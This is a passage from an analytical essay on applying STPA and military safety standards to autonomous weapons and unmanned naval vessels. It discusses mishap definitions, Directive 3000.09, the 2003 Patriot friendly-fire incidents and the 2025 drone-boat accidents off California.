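Analysts also differ in how they apply STPA. McCafferty and Bumgardner decided to leave out cases that depend on multiple failures, so they removed an unsafe control action that could occur only after several mistakes in a row, including a wrong startup procedure and a lapse in crew communication. Abrecht and colleagues count the ability to find combinations of failures as one of STPA's main advantages. The same scenario could therefore appear in one team's analysis and not in the other's.

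Leveson can fairly answer that the alternatives have a poor record too. She reports that the few scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment all had poor results, and she knew of no evaluation that had tested the accuracy of the risk matrix. Inconsistency is therefore a reason to have more than one team check an analysis, whatever the method, rather than to prefer fault trees.

### Labour and the number of requirements

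The reported effort is modest, at ten person-months for the missile defence analysis and about one for the nuclear analysis. Leveson claims that STPA needed orders of magnitude fewer resources than traditional methods wherever researchers measured the difference, and that one large defence contractor reports saving 15–20% of the whole contract cost. She does not name the contractor or explain the calculation in the slides. But the students in the 2015 experiment needed more time for STPA, and the Dutch team listed time as a drawback. Inexperience might account for part of the difference, since both groups were learning the method as they went.

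Acting on the results of an analysis may take more work than the analysis itself. The supply vessel study produced 171 requirements from 46 unsafe control actions, or about 3.7 for each. At that rate, the 126 unsafe control actions in the Black Hawk analysis would lead to about 470 requirements for just two subsystems of one warning system. A whole helicopter could easily have thousands. If there were 3,000 and each took four hours to review, the reviews would take 12,000 hours, or more than six years of one engineer's time, before anyone changed the design.

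Many of these requirements would overlap. Abrecht sorted the 171 into recommendations on feedback, design, procedures, and training and testing, and a single change to a display can satisfy several of them. A program would have to write some of them even without STPA. The cost is lowest if the analysis is done early, when meeting a requirement means changing a drawing rather than a finished ship. The Black Hawk, supply vessel and missile defence studies were all done late, so they probably understate what STPA can achieve at a given cost.

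A program could measure repeatability and completeness together by having two teams apply STPA to the same system independently. Suppose one team finds 40 real scenarios, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all scenarios, which puts the total near 100. Together the teams found 70, leaving about 30 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy scenarios and miss the hard ones. The same test would work for fault trees, and running it for both methods on one system would be more informative than another comparison of how many scenarios each method finds.

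## Assuring autonomous weapons

Any death that a supply vessel causes is an accident, but a missile is designed to destroy things and kill people, so a safety analyst has to decide which of the deaths it causes are mishaps. MIL-STD-882E counts only "unintentional" harm as a mishap, and with weapons it is often unclear which harm is unintentional.

### Which deaths are mishaps

| Invented case | Did anyone order the launch? | Did anyone intend the harm? | Mishap? |
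|---|---|---|---|
| A missile launches while its crew is loading it and kills two of them | No | No | Yes |
| A crew shoots down an allied aircraft that it takes for a missile | Yes | The crew meant to destroy the object, but not to kill allies | Yes, on a sensible reading |
| Software labels a farm lorry a rocket launcher, and an operator approves the strike | Yes | The operator meant to destroy a launcher, but not to kill a farmer | Yes, on the same reading |
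| A commander attacks a headquarters, expecting to kill three civilians next door, and does | Yes | The commander expected the deaths but did not seek them | Disputed, but probably not |

The premature launch is the easiest case, but the wording may not clearly cover even that. Suppose the missile hits an enemy position that the crew planned to attack an hour later. The crew meant to kill those people, so their deaths are not clearly unintentional. The 2000 revision of the standard would have covered the launch as an "unplanned event". A program should record it under either wording, because the same fault could fire the next missile at anyone.

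In the second and third cases, the answer depends on how one describes the intention. The crew meant to destroy the object on the screen. If that made the harm intentional, no misidentification would be a mishap, and the standard would not cover the most dangerous mistakes targeting software can make. A better test is whether the person who authorised the strike would still have authorised it with correct information about the target and the likely effects. Nobody would have knowingly fired at the ally or the farmer, so both deaths are mishaps.

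The fourth case is harder because philosophers and lawyers often distinguish what people intend from side effects they only foresee. By that distinction, the three deaths are unintentional, and every strike with expected civilian casualties is a mishap. An acquisition official would then have to accept, years in advance, a risk that only a commander in the field can weigh. Under the information test, the strike is not a mishap, because the commander knew what it would do. But if the strike kills ten people because the software's estimate left out a clinic, the additional deaths are a mishap.

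The Department of Defense took a similar position in 2012, in the first version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defined an unintended engagement to include damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

STPA mostly avoids the problem because a loss is any outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, intended or not. Analysts can list "death or injury of civilians" as a loss and look for ways to reduce even the foreseen deaths. They only have to separate out the mishaps when they enter the results in the hazard record.

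### Civilian harm in the 2023 change

Change 1 added the term "civilian harm" to the standard, which covers the fourth case. The term means the death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, as a result of military operations during hostilities. The definition Hales quotes does not contain the word "unintentional", so foreseen deaths count.

The term also covers effects on the services civilians rely on, as far as practicable. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, describe a civilian environment in which urban services depend on one another. A strike on an electricity substation might injure nobody nearby but stop the pumps that supply a hospital with clean water.

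However, Change 1 only adds civilian-harm requirements to the examples of requirements a program should identify. It does not classify civilian harm as a mishap or include it in the risk matrix. Foreseen civilian deaths therefore affect a design only if somebody has written a requirement about them, and no official has to sign to accept them as a risk.

The department's 2022 plan gave three examples of features that safety reviews of future weapons should cover: a way to render a weapon safe, a pre-planned abort after launch, and a scalable yield, which lets a commander choose a smaller explosion. An abort could save the allied aircraft if someone recognised the mistake while the missile was still in flight, and a smaller explosion might spare the civilians nearby. These features also create hazards, since an aborted missile still has to come down somewhere and an enemy might learn to send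 the abort signal. The passages that Hales quotes from Change 1 do not require any weapon to have these features.

The policy behind the change is less secure. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that helps carry out the plan, directs the department to acquire weapons that reduce the risk to civilians but are at least as effective in combat. In March 2025 news organizations reported that the department planned to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the hub for this work, although Congress had established it by law. It is uncertain whether the instruction is still in force.

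Military doctrine still addresses civilian harm. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine with additional material on reducing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon had announced an investigation a few weeks earlier into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Change 1 also remains part of the standard, but telling programs to identify civilian-harm requirements achieves little if nobody in the department is writing any.

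### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover the patrol ship.

Its best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously without a person approving each shot (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. That makes the rule adaptable but hard to test. For example, an engineer cannot tell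 from it whether ten seconds and a blurred picture are enough for an operator to exercise appropriate judgment.

The testing rules require programs to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Changes made after the first operational tests require new testing to show that they have not degraded critical safety features.

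The directive also calls for system safety in accordance with MIL-STD-882E. The directive's definition of failure covers not only broken parts but also decoys, unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and faulty interaction between people and machines. This is much closer to STPA than to a fault tree. But Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that "minimizing" failures means reducing them to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission.

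Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, along with the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, but a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

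Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

| Weapon | Condition for the exemption |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It engages only targets that an operator has selected, and has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised weapon defending a base with personnel, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard | It attacks equipment, not people, to stop a sudden or massed attack |
| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | It attacks equipment, not people |
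| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon, such as a jammer | It acts against equipment |

Scharre's examples of equipment include aircraft, which often carry people. A supervised air defence system can therefore qualify for an exemption even though it could kill an allied crew. It must still meet the directive's testing rules and pass the usual weapon safety reviews.

### Changes to rules and test offices since 2025

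The January 2023 text appears to be current, but its replacement is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due in early September. No new version seems to have been published.

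The memorandum gives some idea of what the update will have to include. It requires AI systems to be reliable, which it defines as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. The patrol ship's clutter filter would have met that definition. The memorandum's definition of controllability is more useful for safety, because it requires people to be able to monitor a system and take corrective action.

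Directive 3000.09 makes the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, responsible for setting standards for realistic tests and judging whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office to 46 people, about half its previous size.

Hegseth then began reorganizing the department's work on autonomy in September 2026. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that an office for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, and a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Testers who work beside the users will learn quickly what matters in the field. But if the task force is also responsible for deploying weapons, it has a reason to pass them. The independent office also has fewer people to check the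 task force's work.

Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that aims to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may order a second safety review for the same use case only if a material change has made the system riskier. Reviewers should complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version followed in November, so programs should work from that one.

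An air defence weapon can become more dangerous without any change to its design if it is moved to a place with more friendly aircraft. Repeating a review of an unchanged system often adds little, but following the memo will be safe only if officials treat such a move as a new use case.

International rules are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for "predictable" and "reliable" operation from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

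### The engagement chain as a control structure

STPA can turn a general demand for human judgment into specific questions about who decides what, and with what information. Consider an invented air defence battery that protects a base. It has four controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What the process model must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Rules of engagement, area, time limits, manual or automatic mode | Operator's reports, flight plans | Where friendly aircraft will fly and which missiles the enemy has |
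| Operator | Authorise, hold fire, abort | Tracks on a display, with the software's labels | What each track really is, and which mode the system is in |
| Targeting software | Launch and guidance orders | Radar echoes, replies from aircraft transponders | Identity, speed and path of each object |
| Weapon | Steering, detonation, self-destruction | Its own sensor, guidance updates | Where the target is and whether anyone has ordered an abort |

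The analysts choose two hazards for the whole system:

- **H-A:** The battery is engaging something that the commander does not intend to attack
- **H-B:** An incoming missile is too close for the battery to stop it

The analysis then covers three of the operator's commands. "Authorise" permits a launch, "hold fire" forbids one, and "abort" makes a missile in flight destroy itself.

| Type | Authorise | Hold fire | Abort |
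|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Operator does not authorise a launch when a missile is approaching the base [H-B] | Operator does not order hold fire when the system is in automatic mode and is tracking a friendly aircraft as a missile [H-A] | Operator does not abort when the interceptor is heading for a friendly aircraft [H-A] |
| Provided | Operator authorises a launch when the track is a friendly aircraft [H-A] | Operator orders hold fire when a missile is approaching [H-B] | Operator aborts the only interceptor that can still reach an incoming missile [H-B] |
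| Wrong time or order | Operator authorises a launch too late to stop the missile [H-B] | Operator orders hold fire after the interceptor has left, in the belief that this will stop it [H-A] | Operator aborts too late for the friendly aircraft to escape the explosion [H-A] |
| Wrong duration | Operator leaves a standing authorisation in force after the attack has ended and friendly aircraft have returned [H-A] | Operator keeps hold fire in force after the friendly aircraft has gone and a missile is approaching [H-B] | Does not apply, because the abort is a single signal |

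A program that addressed only H-A could eliminate that hazard by never letting the battery fire. Including H-B requires the analysts to consider the people on the base as well. Several cells differ only in what the track really is, which the operator cannot observe directly.

### Why an operator's approval is a weak control

An approval step protects people only if the operator can tell when the software is wrong. Suppose the software mislabels 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft as missiles. An operator with an independent source, such as a voice link to air traffic controllers, might catch nine out of ten mistakes, which would leave 1 in 100,000. An operator who sees only a missile symbol moving towards the base might catch one mistake in 20. That leaves about 1 in 10,500, almost the same as having no operator at all. (These figures are invented.)

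The weakness is in the feedback, so telling operators to be more careful won't fix it. The display needs some evidence of a track's identity that does not depend on the software's classification. Trainers can also insert false tracks into exercises and measure how many the operators reject. If an operator approves every track, the weapons program should not count those approvals as a safeguard when it rates the software's degree of control.

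Removing the approval step makes the design even more sensitive to inattention. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV, although a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A battery that needs authorisation does not fire if the operator misses a track, whereas one that needs only monitoring fires unless the operator notices the mistake and aborts in time. But monitoring protects the base better against H-B when dozens of missiles arrive at once, which is why air defence systems have automatic modes.

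### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The next day a US F-16's instruments warned of a hostile radar, and its pilot fired at a Patriot radar, killing no one. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

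The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, listed several causes of the Tornado's loss. They fit readily into the STPA framework:

| Controller | Unsafe action | Why it made sense at the time | A requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | Labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars | The criteria covered missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them | Match the criteria to the missiles the enemy actually has |
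| Battery crew | Fired in self-defence | The display showed a missile coming at them, no friendly reply arrived, and they had about a minute to decide | Give the crew a second source of identity |
| Higher headquarters | Did not stop the launch | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it had only an indirect link | Restrict what a battery may engage without a full link |
| Tornado crew | Flew towards the battery without a working identification signal | They may have had no warning of the fault | Warn crews when the transponder stops replying |

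The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so the accident probably involved a component failure. A fault tree could easily include that failure, but it would be less likely to include the classification criteria, which worked as designed. Because communications equipment was missing, the crew also lacked the wider picture that might have exposed the mistake. The board thought the software would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

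The loss of the F/A-18 involved a different kind of command. According to *Army of None* (2018), a false track on the display appeared to be a ballistic missile, and the crew received an order to bring the launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired without a separate order. An analyst who looked only at the "fire" command would miss the unsafe control action, which was readying the launchers while the system was in automatic mode and the track was false.

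A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

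The same software deserved less trust in Iraq because enemy missiles were rare there. Suppose again that it mislabels 1 in 10,000 friendly flights, and that it correctly labels every real missile. In 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than 1 in 200 would be wrong. An operator whose experience came from that war would be badly prepared for Iraq.

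This analysis relies on hindsight, so it doesn't show that an STPA team would have found these scenarios in 2002. But the causes suggest where such a team should look. An analyst who asked what else could match the missile criteria, or what a battery does without its communications, would have had a fair chance of finding the Tornado scenario.

### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft together

It was safe to order the launchers to ready in manual mode, or to use automatic mode with the launchers on standby, but unsafe to order them to ready in automatic mode. Andrew Kopeikin's doctoral thesis at MIT (2024) extends STPA to search for such unsafe combinations of control actions, particularly in teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Ordinary STPA can also find them, but only if the analyst remembers to include one controller's command in the context of another's.

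The number of cases grows quickly when an analyst considers several aircraft together. If five uncrewed aircraft can each attack or hold, there are 10 cases in each context when they are taken one at a time, but 2^5, or 32, when they are taken together. If the aircraft are interchangeable, the analyst can instead consider three cases, in which none, some or all of them attack. None might attack an incoming missile because each leaves it to the others. If two attack the same target, the first might destroy it, and the second aircraft's missile might then lock on to something else nearby.

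Adding aircraft also divides the operator's attention. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can manage. They estimate it by dividing the time a machine can safely go without attention by the time each check takes, then adding one. If an aircraft can fly unattended for nine minutes and each check takes one minute, the operator can manage 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 aircraft.

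This average is misleading for weapons because decisions to attack tend to arrive together. Suppose four of the ten aircraft find targets at the same moment, each request expires after 60 seconds, and a proper decision takes 20 seconds. The operator has time for only three proper decisions, so either the fourth request will expire or the operator will rush all four. In one loss scenario, the operator approves an attack by one aircraft while still looking at the picture from another.

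STPA leads to practical requirements for such a team. An approval should apply only to the aircraft and target on the screen, and if a request expires, the aircraft should not attack. The software could also stagger the aircraft's arrival so that requests don't come all at once. A ten-aircraft team that requests one decision at a time may be safer than a four-aircraft team that requests four simultaneously.

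### Law, deception and untested conditions

A complete hazard record would not establish that a strike was lawful. The law of war requires commanders to compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of an attack, and the risk matrix has no entry for military advantage. The Department of Defense also notes that civilian harm does not necessarily indicate a violation. Even a weapon that works perfectly could be used in an unlawful attack. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires a separate legal review. STPA can help lawyers with the narrower task of checking whether legal limits reach the weapon. For example, an update to the list of protected buildings might arrive after launch.

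Probabilities estimated from tests are also less reliable when an enemy can change the conditions. As with the patrol ship's staged encounters, a clean test record for the battery supports a claim only about flights like the ones in the tests. An enemy who finds a way to jam the aircraft's identification signals can make a previously rare case happen often. Analysts using STPA ask how feedback could be false, including through jamming and decoys, but the method cannot list tricks that nobody on the team has thought of.

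An adversary may even use deception to cause friendly fire. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego's office asked how the updated directive will prevent autonomous systems from killing US service members. It also asked whether the department had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit such incidents to undermine US basing rights abroad. To account for that threat to basing rights, an analyst would have to add the loss of an ally's cooperation to the list of losses.

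Finally, a weapon may meet conditions its testers never tried. The directive's rule that it must stop or request help works well for limits the weapon can measure, such as time and area. It works less well for a limit such as "more friendly aircraft than the designers assumed", because the weapon might misidentify those aircraft as missiles. Someone therefore has to watch for such changes, and the directive requires a monitoring regime before the senior officials approve fielding.

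The department's record on monitoring AI projects is discouraging. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on six projects reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four projects had requirements that did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

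## Assuring unmanned vessels

An unmanned vessel can kill people in a collision even if it carries no weapons. These vessels range from speedboats to ocean-going ships. Anyone assuring their safety has to account for the work a crew used to do.

### What leaves with the crew

Strickland, in *Design Considerations for Unmanned Surface Vessels in Naval Service*, calls removing the people "the trivial answer" to the question of how to design an unmanned vessel. On a crewed ship, somebody smells smoke, hears a foghorn, tightens a leaking pipe or takes the wheel when the autopilot behaves oddly. MIL-STD-882E ranks measures that rely on such people last in its order of precedence, but many ships depend on them.

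When a ship has no crew, some of the crew's tasks move ashore. An operator in a remote operations centre can watch a camera and order a turn if the camera points the right way, the link works and the operator isn't busy with another ship. Other tasks, such as tightening a pipe, can't be done from ashore. As an invented example, if a crew would repair nine out of ten engine faults at sea, the same engine would strand an unmanned ship ten times as often.

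The likely victims change as well, since most of the people an unmanned vessel can hurt are on other vessels, though mechanics, boarding parties and shipwrecked people may be aboard at times. In August 2025 Jeans reported for Reuters that Ukraine's drone boats cost close to $250,000 each and that American ones can cost a few million. On the military standard's scale, the loss of a $250,000 boat is Marginal and the loss of a $3 million boat is Critical. Either boat could kill a fisherman, which is Catastrophic. A program that treats its boats as expendable could easily rate the loss of the boat instead of the death.

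Civilian rules do not always put people on other vessels first either. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which covers autonomous cargo ships. The first sentence of its chapter on risk assessment lists risks to people on board, the environment and the ship, but not to people on other vessels. The code's rules on fallback states do protect them.

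### Fallback states at sea

In the Code, a ship's operational envelope describes the conditions that the ship as a whole can handle, such as its area, traffic, weather and link coverage. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers chose and tested beforehand. If it doesn't reach one, it is in an unsafe state. A ship can lose a function without leaving its envelope. For example, if one of its two radars breaks but the other is good enough for the conditions, the ship is only in a degraded state.

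This scheme depends on the ship detecting that it has left the envelope. Wind speed and link quality are easy to measure, but the hypothetical patrol ship that filtered out a wooden boat would have continued normal operation until it hit the boat. The right fallback also depends on where the ship is.

| Event | Possible fallback | When the fallback becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Another vessel is on a collision course | Slow down, turn away or stop | The other vessel has already turned to pass where it expected open water |
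| The satellite link drops | Wait, continue on an approved route, or go to a meeting point | The waiting place is in a shipping lane, or an enemy jammed the link to make the vessel stop |
| Propulsion fails | Anchor, or drift while warning other vessels | The water is too deep to anchor and the wind is blowing towards rocks |
| Fire breaks out | Cut off fuel and air, and release extinguishing gas | A mechanic is in the compartment, or the shutdown stops the ship in traffic |
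| Another boat takes the vessel in tow | Lock the engine off | The tow line breaks near rocks and nobody can restart the engine |
| Strangers come aboard | Stop, lock the controls and alert the operator | They are pirates who want the vessel to stop |
| An armed vessel loses contact | Cut power to the launchers | A recovery crew approaches without knowing whether this worked |

Ships avoid one another under the international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREGs. When the courses of two motor vessels cross, the vessel that has the other on its right gives way, and the other vessel normally holds its course and speed so that its movements are predictable. A vessel that stops whenever its software's confidence is low can disrupt this arrangement. Suppose a drone boat moving at 10 metres a second crosses 300 metres ahead of a trawler moving at 5 metres a second. If the drone keeps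 going, it will be 600 metres past the trawler's track when the trawler reaches the crossing point. If it stops on the track, the trawler's skipper has one minute to notice and turn.

In a shipping lane, the other vessel might be a tanker that needs more than a kilometre to stop and could run aground if it swerved. Under the Code, action to avoid one collision should not create another intolerable risk. If a drone can still detect traffic and steer, leaving the lane slowly with the flow of traffic will usually be safer than stopping in it. If it can do neither, it has to stop and warn everyone nearby.

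The Code also aims to keep problems with the communications link from causing accidents at sea. It requires data to be ranked by priority so that a large file does not delay an urgent order. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore must show which one. With naval vessels, an enemy can also jam the link. A vessel that always stops when it loses contact is easy to capture by jamming, but one that always continues may enter waters that its commander has since closed. One compromise is to continue on an approved route for a set time and then go to a waiting area away from traffic. Designers would need to give each vessel its own area, because jamming could otherwise send a whole group to the same place at once.

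If the engines fail, help may be far away. A tug travelling at 12 knots takes 50 hours to cover 600 nautical miles, while a ship drifting at one knot moves 50 nautical miles. Under the Code, the ship should have anchors that work remotely or automatically and enough electricity to keep essential systems running. In deep water the anchor cannot hold the ship, so other vessels rely on its lights and position broadcasts to avoid it. If the batteries run out on the second night, the ship becomes an unlit obstacle. A spare engine will not help if both engines burn contaminated fuel from the same tank. *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025), a South Korean study, also warns that a shared weakness can disable equipment and its backup together.

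Fire is in one way easier to fight without a crew, because extinguishing gas can fill a compartment without suffocating anyone. In port, however, a mechanic may be inside, so the Code requires a warning before the gas is released and a way to isolate the system before anyone enters. It also requires independent means of detecting and confirming a fire, which makes one bad sensor less likely to shut down a ship in traffic.

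Boarding is harder to plan for, since the vessel cannot easily distinguish thieves from shipwreck survivors, and accelerating to shake them off could kill either. The Code calls for a way to detect intruders, but also for shelter for rescued people and a way for them to talk to the operations centre. An intruder may also come in over the network, without touching the helm. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) analyses the command that starts a ship's ballast pump and lists ways it could lead to losses.

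All of these events are more dangerous on an armed vessel. A fire can set off ammunition without an order to shoot, regardless of who has the authority to give one. A recovery crew should not come alongside until the vessel has signaled that its launchers are safe, because silence could mean that its radio is broken.

### The accidents off California

Drone boats were involved in two accidents during US Navy tests in the summer of 2025. In June, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but he was rescued and declined medical attention. In July, a boat built by Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit the Saronic boat's starboard side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water.

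Reuters obtained videos of the July collision, and four people familiar with the June accident described it to Jeans. The causes are much less certain. One anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) dates the first accident to 23 June and attributes it to someone accidentally sending a command that started the engine. Both accounts could be right if the software passed on a mistaken command that it should have refused.

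The Navy declined to comment and does not appear to have published findings on either accident. Two of Jeans's sources said that after the accidents, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. The pause does not establish that the software caused either accident, and L3Harris defended its product's safety. It is also unclear whether a person or software was steering the moving boat in July, and whether that boat had detected the stalled one.

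An analyst could have written down both dangerous commands before the tests without knowing any of these details:

| Unsafe control action | Questions for the test team |
|---|---|
| Operator or control software provides an engine start when another boat has the vessel in tow | How many people and programs can start the engine? How does the software know about the tow? Can the towing crew lock the engine off by hand? |
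| Operator or control software does not provide a turn or a stop when another test boat is stationary ahead | Does a stalled boat keep sending its position? Who orders the other boats to stop? Do the people fixing the fault and the people running the other boats see the same picture? |

The test team may have asked some of these questions, and a careful planner could have thought of them without STPA. The questions also benefit from hindsight. Still, the first row leads to a cheap requirement, a switch on the drone boat that the towing crew sets by hand and that no remote command can override. The MASS Code has a similar rule to stop anyone from starting machinery remotely while people on board are working on it, but the rule does not mention a crew towing the vessel from another boat.

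### STPA studies of autonomous ships

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that STPA does not need a large record of past accidents, which makes it appealing to researchers in this field. Their studies mostly find problems in the software and in the exchange between ship and shore. The South Korean study of ships in a degraded state found four main risk factors: loss of situational awareness, delayed commands, poor coordination between systems, and information that one side has and the other lacks.

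In *Preliminary Results of a System-theoretic Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships' Safety*, Wróbel, Krata and Montewka (2019) analysed a merchant ship that would sail without direct human control. They listed 23 hazards, 15 of them physical, five organizational and three environmental. These included the ship causing another vessel to run aground and injuring people who are aboard by accident or illegally. They sorted the possible remedies into those involving people, software and hardware, and judged the software remedies the most uncertain. They also called it misguided to think that autonomy removes the human factor, since people still design, supervise and manage the ships.

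Agreement between STPA studies of unmanned vessels is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them start from similar simplified designs. Wróbel and colleagues built their model from published concepts and called their results incomplete. According to the South Korean study, several earlier teams had too little technical information to draw a control structure, the diagram on which the rest of an STPA depends.

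Some of the analyses are also loose. *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025) covers a remote operator, the operator's interface and a ship's autonomous controller. It identifies four losses, 12 hazards and 16 unsafe control actions. Many of the hazards, such as "loss of signal or data", are causes of hazards in STPA's terms. The study links loss of communication to lost property and a failed mission but not to loss of life, although an operator who cannot contact a ship cannot stop it from hitting somebody. One countermeasure makes operators confirm critical commands. This would catch slips, and might have caught an accidental engine start, but it would take seconds in a close encounter. Hasbullah and Theotokatos acknowledge that their reliance on secondary data may limit the accuracy of their results.

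The South Korean study repeats the claim that STPA finds every accident scenario that older methods find. A Norwegian master's thesis, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Applied to the Operation of Fully Autonomous Vessels*, suggests that the older methods can still add to STPA's results. It compared STPA with a functional version of failure modes and effects analysis and with control HAZOP, which uses guide words to prompt questions about a control system. The guide words exposed additional unsafe control actions in how parts of the ship exchange information. The thesis also adopted the older methods' fixed set of categories for loss scenarios, including communication, human factors and mechanical parts, so that a lone analyst would be less likely to overlook one.

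A more recent approach is to run two methods at once. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas (2026), in *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, developed an STPA and a fault tree together from one description of a freight ship in busy North Sea traffic. They found five dominant routes to an accident:

- The ship's sensors give a poor picture of its surroundings.
- Something disturbs communication.
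- The ship and the operations centre conflict over who is in control.
- The ship does not carry out a manoeuvre as intended.
- The ship misjudges the risk of collision.

The shared description helps with failures that affect the ship and the operations centre together, because these failures appear in both analyses. "Dominant" here refers to minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. The structure of the tree determines these sets without data on how often each event occurs, so "dominant" does not necessarily mean frequent.

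Few of these studies check their results against real operations. *A systems approach to hazard identification* (2024) does so for a small solar- and wave-powered unmanned vehicle, using experience from several field campaigns. More comparisons like this would be more useful than another analysis of a hypothetical cargo ship. The Navy could contribute by releasing what it learned from the 2025 tests.

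### Crewed ships as a baseline

The MASS Code aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but conventional ships can collide even when no equipment has failed. The US Navy had three collisions and a grounding in 2017. Two of the collisions, between the destroyers USS *Fitzgerald* and USS *John S. McCain* and merchant ships, killed 17 sailors. According to the Navy's investigation, the *McCain*'s crew unknowingly moved steering control to another console and thought they had lost it. Similar confusion could arise over whether an unmanned ship or its operations centre is steering.

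*Safety in U.S. Navy Navigation Applying STAMP Processes to Surface Ship Collisions* (Canady, 2023) analyses two of the 2017 collisions with CAST, the counterpart of STPA for investigating past accidents. Like STPA, CAST covers more than the mistakes of the people on watch. Canady compared the results with the Navy's own findings, out of concern that the Navy had not dealt with the fundamental causes and that another collision was imminent. Causes that lie in how a fleet trains its people or plans its operations would remain even if its vessels had no crew.

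The baseline also depends on the years chosen. Canady counts 12 incidents between 2007 and 2017. If these include the four in 2017, the previous ten years averaged 0.8 a year, and a target based on 2017 alone would allow five times as many incidents a year as one based on those ten years.

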